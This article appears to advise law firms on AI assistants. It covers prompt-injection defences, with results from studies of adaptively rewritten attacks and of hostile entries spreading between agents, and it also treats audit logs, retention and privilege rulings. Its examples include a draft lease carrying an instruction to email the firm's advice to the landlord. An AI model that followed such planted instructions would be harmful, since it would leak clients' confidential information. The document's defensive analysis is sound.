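Many vendors rely on a detector for injected instructions, or on training the model to ignore them. Both help against clumsy attempts like the one in Brazil, but recent tests suggest that neither is enough against someone who keeps trying.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences in simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. They began with a standard attack that never changes, then let a language model rewrite the attack over six rounds, learning only how often each version worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against three detectors or filters protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model:

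| Defence | Standard attack | Rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The rewritten attack was less successful against a stronger model, getting past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI, because these filters removed harmless text along with the attacks. The problem may be worse for legal documents, since a lease consists largely of instructions.

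Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. The rewritten attack succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3% of the time when users specified exactly what they wanted, and 54.2% of the time when the request left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A lawyer who tells an agent to "deal with the landlord's email" is likewise leaving the choice of action to the email.

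Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but not completely. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used teams of AI agents to search for wording that would make a model take an unrelated action in 100 simulated tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of seven models, resisted the attacks in 87 tasks after 150 attempts and in 66 after the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10 tasks, and three leading open-weight models resisted in one task each.

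These are severe conditions. Kurakin and colleagues, who work for Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, switched off Google's defences outside the model. The attacking agents also received a score after every attempt, whereas an opponent who sends a law firm a document normally doesn't learn how the firm's assistant responded. The target actions were harmless, so some models might have refused a more suspicious one. Still, resistance depended heavily on the attacker. Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when the attacking model was an older Gemini, but failed in 13 tasks when the attacker was Argon itself. A good score today may therefore not hold once attackers have stronger models.

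Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which tailoring attacks to twelve published defences raised success rates from almost zero to more than 90%, and they conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on training the model.

### Fixed rules on where data may go

The strongest defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. They use ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from and block any action that breaks a fixed rule, however persuasive the hostile text is. Restricting the channels a system can use does not prevent every leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a firm allows email at all, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible message. A rule based on the data's origin and permitted readers can block that message and let other email through.

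FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data by whether its source is trusted and by who may read it. When the agent combines documents, the result keeps the stricter label of each kind. If a memo is open to the lawyer and the client, and a draft lease is open to the lawyer, the client and the landlord, only the lawyer and the client may receive a summary of both.

Suppose that a lawyer asks an agent to summarise the landlord's latest draft and email the summary to the client:

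1. The software fetches the draft, labels it untrusted and stores it under a name such as "document 1". The model that plans the work sees only the name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise document 1. The software stores the summary under another name, with the same label.
3. The planning model asks to send the summary to the client. The software checks that the decision to send and the client's address came from the lawyer's request, and that the client may read the summary.

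An instruction in the draft to email the firm's advice to the landlord never reaches the planning model. If the planning model opens the draft itself, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the rule blocks the email. When a task depends on what a document contains, the second model can be limited to a yes or no answer, so a hostile document has only one bit of influence over what happens next.

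Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent without rules fell for 152 attacks. With the rules on, no real attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The rules were expensive, though, as the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
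|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES can do some of the work that the rules would otherwise block, but on these figures it still completes only half the tasks. With o1, a stronger model, its average lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules rose from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were by design, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

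CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two models in a similar way, but its planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before any document arrives. A document can therefore affect the values in the program but can't add a step. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software records each value's source and permitted readers, and a policy allows or denies each action on that basis.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. The loss is smaller with newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that an agent shares among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable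 5. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, and they ran CaMeL without any rules on where data may go. A law firm would need such rules, which would probably block more tasks. One of the researchers also helped create CaMeL.

The guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a hostile database entry could still cause three agents, each running CaMeL, to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent treated the entry as untrusted but included it in a message to the next agent, which took the whole message as a trusted instruction. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped every attack in their tests, with a further loss of 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The attacks in that test never changed, and GPT-5.5 resisted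 all of them with no extra defence, so multi-CaMeL's design is better evidence for it than the test results.

Law firms can't add either system to an assistant they have bought. Neither requires changes to the model, but both require control of the software around it, which usually belongs to the vendor. A firm should ask the vendor whether a fixed rule or a model's judgement controls when data may leave, and whether the rule still applies when one agent passes work to another. The firm can also help by recording the source of each incoming document, because the rules depend on accurate labels. If a lawyer pastes the landlord's wording into an internal note, the store will treat it as the firm's own text.

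These rules control what an agent does but don't make its summaries accurate. As Costa and colleagues acknowledge, a hostile email can still make the second model produce an empty summary. The landlord's draft could also make it omit a change to the notice clause, and the software would send that summary to the client because no rule forbids it. A lawyer still has to read an opponent's document before relying on a summary of it.

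## Recording what the AI system read

When a filter or an information barrier fails, the firm needs its audit trail to find out which documents reached whom. It also needs the trail when nothing has gone wrong, because a former client may ask whether a screened associate ever saw its file, or a client that refused AI may ask whether an assistant read its documents. The lack of a log entry supports an answer of no only if the log would have recorded the read.

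The audit trail therefore has to be complete and link each document the AI system read to a person and a request. Nobody with a reason to conceal an entry should be able to edit the trail.

### One record, field by field

Suppose that a lawyer for the retail chain asks again about the notice period, this time from inside the lease matter. A full record of that request might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Why the firm needs it |
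|---|---|---|
| Person | J. Okafor, associate, property team | To check the reader against barriers and client restrictions |
| AI system identity | Research assistant 4.2, agent ID 0071, with the model's name and version | To separate software's reads from the lawyer's own |
| Matter | 11862-004, lease renewal | To spot a document from any other matter |
| Request | R-58213: "What notice period did we agree with the landlord?" | To show why the system read anything |
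| Documents retrieved | Signed lease, version 3; draft lease, version 2; deed of variation, version 1; advice memo, version 1 | To list all the text that left the store |
| Documents shown | Signed lease, clause 21; deed of variation, clause 3 | To show which sources the lawyer could see |
| Permission relied on | Okafor's own rights, as a member of the matter team; the store checked them at each fetch | To trace a wrongful read to its cause |
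| Action | Searched and read; wrote and sent nothing | To separate reading from changes and disclosures |
| Approval | None required for reading within the matter | To show who agreed to any riskier step |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:14:02 to 09:14:09 UTC | To match this record with the store's log |
| Result | Answer displayed; four documents released; one refused (number 77120, partners only) | To show what worked and what the controls stopped |

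The permission field is easy to neglect because a log that records only "access allowed" looks complete. If the assistant had read a redundancy plan, the firm would want to know which group gave Okafor access to it. An administrator could then list everything else that group can open and fix the underlying setting rather than just access to that file.

Version numbers matter for a similar reason. The lease that the assistant read in September may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

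### Retrieved and cited

In the sample record, the assistant retrieved four documents but cited two. The advice memo, which covers ways for the tenant to get out of the lease, is not cited. Suppose the answer reads: "The tenant must give nine months' notice, although a shorter period may be arguable." The first half comes from the deed and the second from the memo. If Okafor forwards that sentence to the landlord's agent, the firm has disclosed part of its advice, and nothing in the answer would have shown her that it drew on the memo.

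A log that records only citations would miss the memo. If a typical answer draws on ten passages and cites two, the log omits the other eight, even though they also left the store. The omission is worse if the client refused AI, because the firm broke its promise as soon as the AI vendor received the text, whether or not the answer used it.

The list of retrieved documents includes everything that could have shaped the answer, but the model may have ignored much of it, and no log can show how much a given passage contributed. A firm investigating a disclosure should assume that every retrieved document may have influenced the answer, then read the answer to see what it revealed.

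### Who should write the record

Ordinary software, not the model, should record which documents the model reads, because the model can leave out a document or invent one. Two programs can keep this record.

The AI tool can record who asked, what they asked, which matter they had selected and what the answer cited, but not why the store allowed a read. The store can record which account fetched which version of which document, and under which permission, but it never receives the question. For Okafor's request, the tool's log might contain a question at 09:14:02, and the store's log four reads by Okafor's account over the next few seconds. An investigator can guess that they belong together, but the guess is unreliable if Okafor also had the lease open in Word or was using two AI tools that morning.

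To fix this, the tool can create an identifier for each request, such as R-58213, and send it to the store with every fetch. If both logs include the identifier, software can match their entries exactly. A firm should ask for this feature before buying, since both vendors have to cooperate. If either refuses, the firm can route the connector's traffic through its own gateway, which writes a third record linking the two logs. Either way, the firm should copy the logs every day to a system that neither vendor can edit.

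SharePoint's own log can miss or obscure what an AI system read. According to Microsoft, after a user opens a file, SharePoint doesn't log the same user opening it again for the next five minutes. If a lawyer opens a lease and her AI assistant reads it two minutes later under her account, the log may show only the lawyer's visit. An application with organisation-wide rights appears under a shared name, app@sharepoint, which Microsoft's own compliance features also use. An AI system's reads under that name could therefore be hard to pick out from thousands of routine entries, although other fields may help identify the application.

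### Reconciling the two logs

Suppose the store's log contains 1,240 reads in one day by accounts that use the assistant, and the tool's log contains 1,190. That leaves 50 reads to explain.

The firm shouldn't stop at the total, because entries missing from one log can cancel out entries missing from the other. Matching the logs entry by entry might give this:

| | Store's log | Tool's log |
|---|---|---|
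| In both logs | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| In this log only | 90 | 40 |
| Total | 1,240 | 1,190 |

There are 130 entries to explain, and most will have ordinary causes. Suppose that, of the 90 reads that only the store logged, 46 were lawyers opening files themselves, 22 were browsers fetching files in advance to save time, and 13 were system accounts applying retention rules. The other nine still need an explanation.

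Of the 40 that only the tool logged, 33 might be repeat reads inside the five-minute window, and the other seven might be requests that the store refused. In a thread on Microsoft's forum, *Audit logs for access attempts*, one user describes trying to open files without permission and finding no trace of it in the audit log. One user's test of an earlier version of the service proves little, but a firm can repeat it in ten minutes, and should, because refused attempts are good evidence that a barrier held.

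The purpose of the exercise is to find reads like these nine, where somebody or something used a lawyer's account to read documents that no recorded request called for. The cause could be an unregistered background agent, a second AI tool with its own connection, or a thief with a copied token. Records can also arrive late, sometimes by more than an hour, so it's best to reconcile each day's logs the following afternoon.

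### Reviewing 100,000 reads a day

If a firm's 500 lawyers each make 20 requests a day, and each request draws on ten passages, the AI system reads 100,000 passages a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take 278 hours, or about 35 people working full time. The store will log somewhat fewer read events, since several passages often come from one document, but still too many to check individually, so review has to combine automatic rules with a random sample.

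The most useful rules look for events that other controls should have made impossible. They raise few false alarms, and somebody should investigate every hit:

- a document from a matter other than the one in the request;
- a reader whom the firm has barred from the client's files;
- a document from a collection that the firm has closed to AI; or
- a read without a matching request.

Another rule has to rely on judgement. An average lawyer's AI assistant would read about 200 passages a day, so the firm might flag anyone whose assistant reads more than 400 different documents, or documents from more than eight matters. Spread across documents and matters is a better signal than volume. Smikar, a software vendor, notes in a post on SharePoint logs that heavy reading of one file doesn't look like theft, because bulk theft spreads across many files. It also describes an innocent pattern that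 resembles snooping, in which SharePoint's start page fetches the icons of fifteen sites and the log records fifteen visits. If the threshold flags 2% of lawyers on a given day, the reviewer has ten alerts to check, which might take 50 minutes.

Rules catch only problems that someone anticipated, so the firm should also review a sample of whole requests. The reviewer would read the question, the retrieved documents and the answer together, which might take two minutes per request. Suppose one request in 1,000 retrieves a document that the lawyer shouldn't have seen. A sample of 100 requests a day has about a 10% chance of including at least one such request (1 − 0.999^100), rising to about 88% over 21 working days. At 20 requests a day, the chance over the same 21 days is only about 34%.

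A clean sample can still miss many bad requests. If the reviewer checks 2,100 requests and finds nothing wrong, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.14% of all requests were bad. But the lawyers made 210,000 requests that month, so up to about 300 bad ones would still be consistent with that result.

Reviewing the alerts and the larger sample would together take a little over four hours a day, about half of one person's job. A smaller firm could sample less and weight the sample towards merger, employment and screened matters. Review also helps with repairing permissions, which is slow work. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, recommends reading the list of files in Copilot's records because it reveals oversharing, for instance when a payroll spreadsheet appears.

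### What Microsoft's Copilot records contain

Purview is Microsoft's set of compliance tools, and its audit log receives a record whenever somebody uses Copilot. Auditing of Copilot needs no extra setup where an organisation already has auditing switched on. According to Microsoft, a record can contain:

- the user, the time and the application, such as Word or Teams;
- the agent's name, identifier and version, and the model behind it;
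- each file, email or other item that Copilot accessed, with its location, its sensitivity label and the action taken;
- any policy that blocked access, and whether the action succeeded;
- whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in a particular item; and
- whether Copilot searched the web.

Microsoft says a separate type of record shows when a user exports or copies Copilot's output. This is helpful because the text is then outside Copilot's controls.

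The audit log's most important omission is the text of the question and the answer. One page of Microsoft's documentation confusingly states that the log captures prompts and responses, but the sample records in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* contain only identifying numbers for each message. Microsoft's David Robbins (2026), in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, confirms that the log leaves out the text. The text is stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search for it with separate tools.

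The documented fields don't include the group that gave the user access or a matter number, although the file's location may reveal the number. They also don't show which of the accessed files the answer cited, so a firm has to compare the list of files with the answer in the mailbox. An undated Microsoft training page adds that the records omit the device's identity and that Microsoft doesn't support auditing of Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off.

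The list of accessed files can also mislead a reviewer who reads nothing else. In one of Microsoft's sample records, from 2023, a user asks Copilot something in Word. The accessed list is empty and the open document appears under a separate heading for context, so a search of that list alone would suggest that Copilot had read no files.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Copilot's audit records omitted some file reads until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, and Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells monitoring software, found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also failed to log certain changes administrators made to agents' sharing and sign-in settings in August and September 2025. Microsoft repaired the logging by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four affected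 event types were again being logged inconsistently. A firm can catch missing reads itself by having the assistant read a harmless test file every week and checking that the entry appears.

Microsoft keeps different parts of the trail for different periods:

| Record | Default period | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot interactions | 180 days | Up to a year if the user has an E5 licence (Microsoft's top business tier) or equivalent; up to ten years with an add-on |
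| File activity in SharePoint and OneDrive | One year for users with those licences, 180 days for others | The same add-on |
| Non-Microsoft AI applications | 180 days, and only if the firm turns on pay-as-you-go billing | |
| Text of prompts and answers | Usually until the user deletes the chat | The firm's retention policy or a legal hold |
| Copilot's saved memories | Until a user or administrator deletes them | Neither retention policies nor legal holds apply |

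The first two rows mean that if a former client complains after nine months, a firm on the default settings may still have SharePoint's record that an account opened the file but will have lost Copilot's record of the request. Extending the retention period then won't recover it, because Microsoft applies a new retention policy only to records created after the change. The third row matters to any firm using Claude or ChatGPT alongside Copilot, since it might assume that Purview has been logging those tools too.

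### The log as a confidential store

A log that follows this advice shows what every lawyer in the firm is working on, and for whom. The prompts may be more sensitive than the documents, because lawyers tend to put their worries about a case into a question before writing them in a memo.

According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an AI agent built by the security startup CodeWall got into the production database of Lilli, an internal AI assistant used by tens of thousands of consultants at McKinsey, on 28 February 2026. The agent got in through a part of the system that didn't require anyone to sign in. CodeWall told McKinsey the next day. It claimed to have reached 57,000 user accounts and 46.5 million chat messages, which were stored as plain text and covered strategy, mergers and client work.

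CodeWall's further claim of 728,000 confidential files is much weaker. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had accessed only the files' names and that the files themselves were stored separately. NHI Mgmt Group also describes CodeWall's evidence about the files as metadata. Wharton's account and The Stack both repeat the claim without that qualification.

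McKinsey confirmed the flaw, fixed it within hours and found no evidence of access to client data or client confidential information, according to the AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company*. That finding is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's description of the messages. CodeWall gains publicity from reporting a large number and McKinsey has clients to reassure, so neither account establishes how much client information the messages contained or how many of them anybody read.

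The lesson for a law firm holds even if McKinsey's version is correct. Storing the files separately protected their contents, but the conversations about them were in the exposed database. CodeWall argued that the file names alone were sensitive and reported that employees' search histories revealed what they were working on.

A firm should therefore protect the log at least as well as its most restricted matter. Information barriers have to cover it, or a screened associate could learn about the landlord dispute by reading her colleagues' questions. Reviewers need clearance for the matters they check, which may mean dividing the work between two people. Microsoft has required a separate viewer role to read Copilot prompts in its monitoring tool, and a firm should give that role to very few people. No AI system should have standing access to the log.

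### Full text or metadata

A full-text log keeps the questions, answers and passages, while a metadata-only log keeps just the identifiers, times and permissions. The full text is far better evidence. If a former client asks what a screened associate learned, metadata can show that the assistant retrieved a settlement memo for her, but only the answer shows whether she saw the settlement figure. Her question can matter as much, since she may have typed in something she knew from her old firm.

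Logging only metadata, rather than the documents' text, limits what a thief could steal and what an opponent in litigation might be able to demand. Even metadata can be sensitive, because a document's title can give away a confidential deal. The log can record document numbers instead of titles, so that a reviewer has to look up each title in the store, which applies its own permissions.

The firm can mostly settle what to save by considering each kind of text separately. If the store preserves old versions, the firm has little reason to save the passages, because it can find them again from the document number, version and clause. Saving them would copy about 25 million passages of client documents into a second place every year. Questions and answers can't be recovered from a reference, since a model may answer the same question differently later. The firm should keep them for a limited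 time, separately from the metadata, and lawyers should file the important ones in the matter's workspace, as they would an email, so that the matter's own access list and barriers apply.

### How long to keep it

Metadata is often needed late, since a complaint about confidentiality may arrive years after the matter closes. It also takes little storage. At 100,000 reads per working day, seven years of metadata is 175 million entries, or about 175 gigabytes if each takes a kilobyte, so it is sensible to keep it as long as the matter's own file. Keeping questions and answers for 90 days gives reviewers time to investigate an alert while limiting what a thief could take.

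The firm has to choose these retention periods before launch. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that organisations without policies risk losing data they may need for audits, litigation or security investigations. Microsoft has also made shorter periods easier to set by letting administrators delete AI conversations on a different schedule from Teams chats (*Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps*, 2026). Coverage used to vary between Copilot applications, but itelio's *Retention support expanded to all supported Microsoft Copilot apps* reports that one policy has covered all supported applications since 17 June 2026.

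Messages can remain after the retention period ends. In Microsoft's example, a message under a one-day policy may survive for 16 days. It can take a week to reach a holding folder, must stay there for at least a day, and may wait another week for the process that erases it. On the same schedule, text under a 30-day policy can remain for 45 days. A firm that has promised clients deletion within 30 days would need to set the policy to 15 days.

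A legal hold suspends deletion, but it doesn't preserve Copilot's memories, and deleting a conversation doesn't remove the memories created from it. A firm could therefore lose a memory it had a duty to preserve as evidence, or accidentally keep client information it had promised to delete. The safest course is to switch memory off for matters where either obligation is likely to arise.

Removing one client's conversations is also slow. Microsoft limits its targeted deletion tool to ten items per mailbox at a time because it designed the tool for responding to incidents. If a lawyer's mailbox holds 300 prompts and answers about a client that has withdrawn consent, an administrator must run the deletion 30 times for that lawyer alone. Waiting for a 90-day retention period to end may be more practical, if the firm told the client about the wait when it asked for consent.

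## Protecting privilege when AI systems read the files

An opponent in a lawsuit may demand the same conversation histories and logs that help a firm investigate a disclosure. It may also demand the memos, if it can argue that giving them to an AI system waived privilege. In the United States, a client usually waives privilege by voluntarily disclosing a communication to any outsider. A party generally loses work product protection, however, only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Much of the early case law on AI depends on that difference.

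### The first rulings

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used the consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences after learning he was the target of a federal investigation. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers conceded that they hadn't told him to use Claude. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that neither privilege nor work product protected the documents.

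Judge Jed Rakoff found that Heppner's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy let the company train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought it was perhaps a closer call whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, since he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But Heppner had acted on his own, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make them privileged. The work product claim failed because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them.

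The part of the opinion that matters most for standing access is a footnote. Heppner's lawyers said he had typed information from them into Claude. Rakoff wrote that even if that information was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff first ruled from the bench, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan protected a litigant's use of AI from discovery in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the defendants demanded all information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request as too late. In the alternative, he held that the material was not discoverable and that the work-product doctrine protected it anyway. He reasoned that using ChatGPT hadn't waived the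 protection because AI programs are "tools, not persons", and Warner hadn't disclosed anything to an adversary.

Patti's reasoning on AI carries less weight because the motion failed on timing alone. He also didn't decide whether privilege would survive, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out.

*Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, contains the fullest reasoning in favour of protection. Archie Morgan was also representing himself, in an employment discrimination case. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that work-product protection covers a party's own preparation for a lawsuit, including with AI. She accepted that public AI tools collect users' data but did not think this ended all expectation of privacy, since Google also holds Gmail users' messages. She still ordered Morgan to name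 any tool he had used with the company's confidential documents, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), the plaintiffs instead subpoenaed the AI vendor, OpenAI, for the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, had used to prepare court filings. Justice Rhonda Fischer of the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County quashed the subpoena on 4 June 2026 because she found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. Her own reasoning is brief. In New York, too, an opponent can overcome the protection for litigation material by showing substantial need and an inability to get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, so another subpoena might succeed.

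The judges in the February rulings disagree about the law on work product, although Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* treats the rulings as consistent because both judges applied old rules to different facts. Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. But Rakoff refused to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil case from his own district in which a magistrate judge had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. A company facing a civil suit in New York therefore can't assume that its employees' own AI notes are protected.

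Later state decisions are split in the same way. The Texas Business Court held on 3 June that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can qualify as work product, after the judge had reviewed them privately, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). In Massachusetts, the judge in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments* ruled against an investor whose romantic partner had asked ChatGPT to answer a letter about a possible default. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* explains that the investor had a lawyer but didn't consult one about using AI. Like Patti, the judge called AI a tool and not a person, but reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that a tool has no thoughts and so its output doesn't reveal a lawyer's.

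Lawyers have a stronger claim to protection when they write the prompts themselves. A&O Shearman's *Legal Privilege In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California reversed an order to produce ChatGPT prompts that counsel had written before filing suit. The prompts contained counsel's mental impressions.

### What the rulings leave open for standing access

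In each of these cases a person chose what to type or upload. No court appears to have ruled on whether an enterprise AI tool with standing access to a document store affects privilege. The late-October surveys of case law from A&O Shearman and Gunderson Dettmer (*AI Tools And Confidentiality*, 2026) describe no such ruling. Casepoint, a legal software vendor, calls the argument for privilege with enterprise tools stronger but "untested in court".

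A memo that a connector fetches was usually privileged before the AI system read it, so the issue is whether the firm or client has waived that privilege. The lawyer's question and the AI system's answer are new text, which must qualify for protection separately. The 2026 rulings mostly concern new text and, apart from Rakoff's footnote, give little guidance on existing documents such as the memo.

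Law firms disagree about how far an enterprise contract helps. DLA Piper (2026) thinks that controls on sharing minimise the risk of waiver but may not remove it. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt*, a post on JD Supra, notes that many enterprise privacy policies also allow disclosure to the government, which counted against Heppner. That clause alone would be a weak reason to find waiver, because a company that stores a firm's files must also obey subpoenas. The policy in *Heppner* went further and let Anthropic disclose personal data in connection with disputes even without a subpoena. A firm should look for a contract that allows disclosure only when the law compels it and that requires the provider to notify the firm.

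Work-product protection often can't make up for a loss of privilege, because it covers only material prepared for litigation. The retail chain's memo on getting out of its lease may have been written for a negotiation, when no lawsuit was expected. In that case, if the client waives privilege, nothing else keeps the memo from the landlord.

### The AI provider as the lawyer's agent

*United States v. Kovel* (1961) is the usual starting point for lawyers who share privileged information with outside helpers. Louis Kovel, a former tax agent with accounting skills, worked for a law firm and refused to tell a grand jury what a client had said to him. The federal appeals court in New York held that privilege could cover such conversations, because an accountant may help a lawyer understand a client's affairs much as an interpreter would. There is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's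 own advice rather than the lawyer's.

An assistant that summarises a long lease for a lawyer looks much like the interpreter in Kovel. The lawyer asks for the summary, uses it to advise the client and remains responsible for the advice. Rakoff cited this line of cases when he wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a lawyer's agent.

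One argument against extending *Kovel* to AI systems is that Rakoff committed himself to little, and Gunderson Dettmer warns that his remark is not a safe harbour. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the appeals court that decided *Kovel* refused to extend it to a lawyer's conversations with an investment banker, because the banker had given the lawyer useful information but hadn't helped him understand what the client had said. A model that proposes its own legal arguments may look more like the banker than an interpreter. An opponent could add that a lawyer doesn't need a model's help to read a lease.

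Standing access also makes it harder to show that the AI system is working at a lawyer's direction. An agent that reads new filings overnight may not be answering any lawyer's request. The *Kovel* argument, like the one from implied authorisation, fails when a search for one client brings up another client's memo. *Kovel* therefore supports searches within one client's matter much better than searches across the firm.

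For firm-wide connectors, a better argument is that the vendor is infrastructure, like the company that hosts the firm's email. Braswell's Gmail comparison supports this, although she was discussing work product. Rakoff rejected a comparison with cloud-based word processing, reasoning that using such software doesn't make anything privileged. That answers a client trying to create privilege by typing into a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a lawyer destroys existing privilege by putting a memo on a vendor's servers, as law firms do every day. The infrastructure argument depends on the contract, and it fails if the vendor uses the text for anything beyond providing the service.

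### Unsecured folders and reasonable care

*Harleysville Insurance v. Holding Funeral Home* (2017) dealt with the consequences of leaving privileged files exposed. An insurer was disputing a fire claim. Its investigator sent an insurance crime bureau a link to a Box folder so that it could see a video, and later put the claims file in the same folder. Anyone with the link could open the folder without a password. The funeral home's lawyers got the link by subpoenaing the bureau and downloaded the whole file.

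A magistrate judge in Virginia held that the insurer had waived both protections, and likened its conduct to leaving the file on a public bench. She also faulted the lawyers who read the file without telling the other side. In October 2017, District Judge James Jones overturned the finding of waiver because the insurer had never meant to give the file to its opponents, and the link contained a long string of random characters that a stranger could hardly have guessed.

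An opponent could still use the case against a firm that carelessly connects an AI assistant to its files. Suppose a permissions report shows that the firm has wrongly shared 8,000 documents, and the firm switches on the assistant anyway. Unlike the insurer, the firm was warned, and each answer may send some text from those documents to an outside company. If an outsider then obtains a memo through the assistant, the firm will struggle to show that it took care.

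The firm answers that Jones protected a folder guarded only by an obscure link, while the firm's connector requires a sign-in and is covered by a confidentiality contract. Oversharing inside a law firm also exposes documents mainly to colleagues who owe the client the same duty of confidentiality. The firm seems to have the stronger argument as long as no outsider has read the document. Its argument is weaker where secondees, clients or the other side's lawyers have accounts in shared workspaces, so the firm should fix those workspaces first and keep dated records of the work.

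A company's policies can also count against privilege. A&O Shearman cites *Scott v. Beth Israel Medical Center* (2007), in which a doctor lost privilege in emails to his lawyer because he had sent them through his employer's system under a policy that disclaimed any expectation of privacy. A company assistant that searches staff mailboxes could bring up such emails between an employee and a personal lawyer.

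### Legal advice inside a company

Companies usually keep privilege in legal advice when they circulate it only to staff who need it for their work. In *FTC v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2002), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld privilege in documents that the company had shared with several of its teams and some outside consultants. The company had to show that it limited circulation to keep the documents confidential, but it didn't have to justify each person's access.

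An AI assistant can cause problems under this rule even if nobody forwards a document. Suppose the retail chain's legal department saves its memo on ending the lease to a site open to all 6,000 employees. A shop manager asks the company's assistant whether her shop will stay open next year, and the answer includes the lawyers' view of the notice clause.

The landlord would argue that the chain never confined the memo to people who needed it. The site's access list would show 6,000 permitted readers, and the audit trail would show that at least one employee with no role in the negotiations received the advice. Before the chain began using the assistant, it could at least have argued that nobody outside the legal department had opened the file.

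On the other hand, the manager works for the company, which holds the privilege, and a junior employee normally has no authority to waive it. Under *GlaxoSmithKline*, the company's overall practice also matters. A chain that restricts its legal files and made one filing mistake should be able to defend its privilege claim over the memo. If its legal department routinely saves advice on open sites, the chain has little evidence that it protects those files.

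Whatever a court decides about the manager, the chain is worse off if she forwards the answer to the landlord's agent. AI summaries also cause a problem in litigation, where reviewers often find privileged documents by looking for lawyers' names. A summary of a memo may contain the advice without the lawyer's name, so the chain may hand it over by mistake.

Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some enterprise services that non-lawyers use to ask legal questions. It suggests setting up legal chatbots as agents of counsel, with lawyers overseeing their use. For this to be more than a label, the legal department would have to decide what the tool may answer, read some of its answers and be available to give the actual advice.

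### What Federal Rule of Evidence 502 can repair

Rule 502(b) deals with mistakes. A disclosure made in a federal proceeding, or to a federal office or agency, doesn't waive privilege or work product if:

1. the disclosure was inadvertent;
2. the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it; and
3. the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

If the chain accidentally hands over an AI summary, it can rely on this rule, but it may have to defend its precautions before a judge. Suppose it produces documents from a set of 50,000, of which 500 are privileged, and its reviewers catch 95% of those. The other 25 slip through, and the landlord can argue about the review process for each of them.

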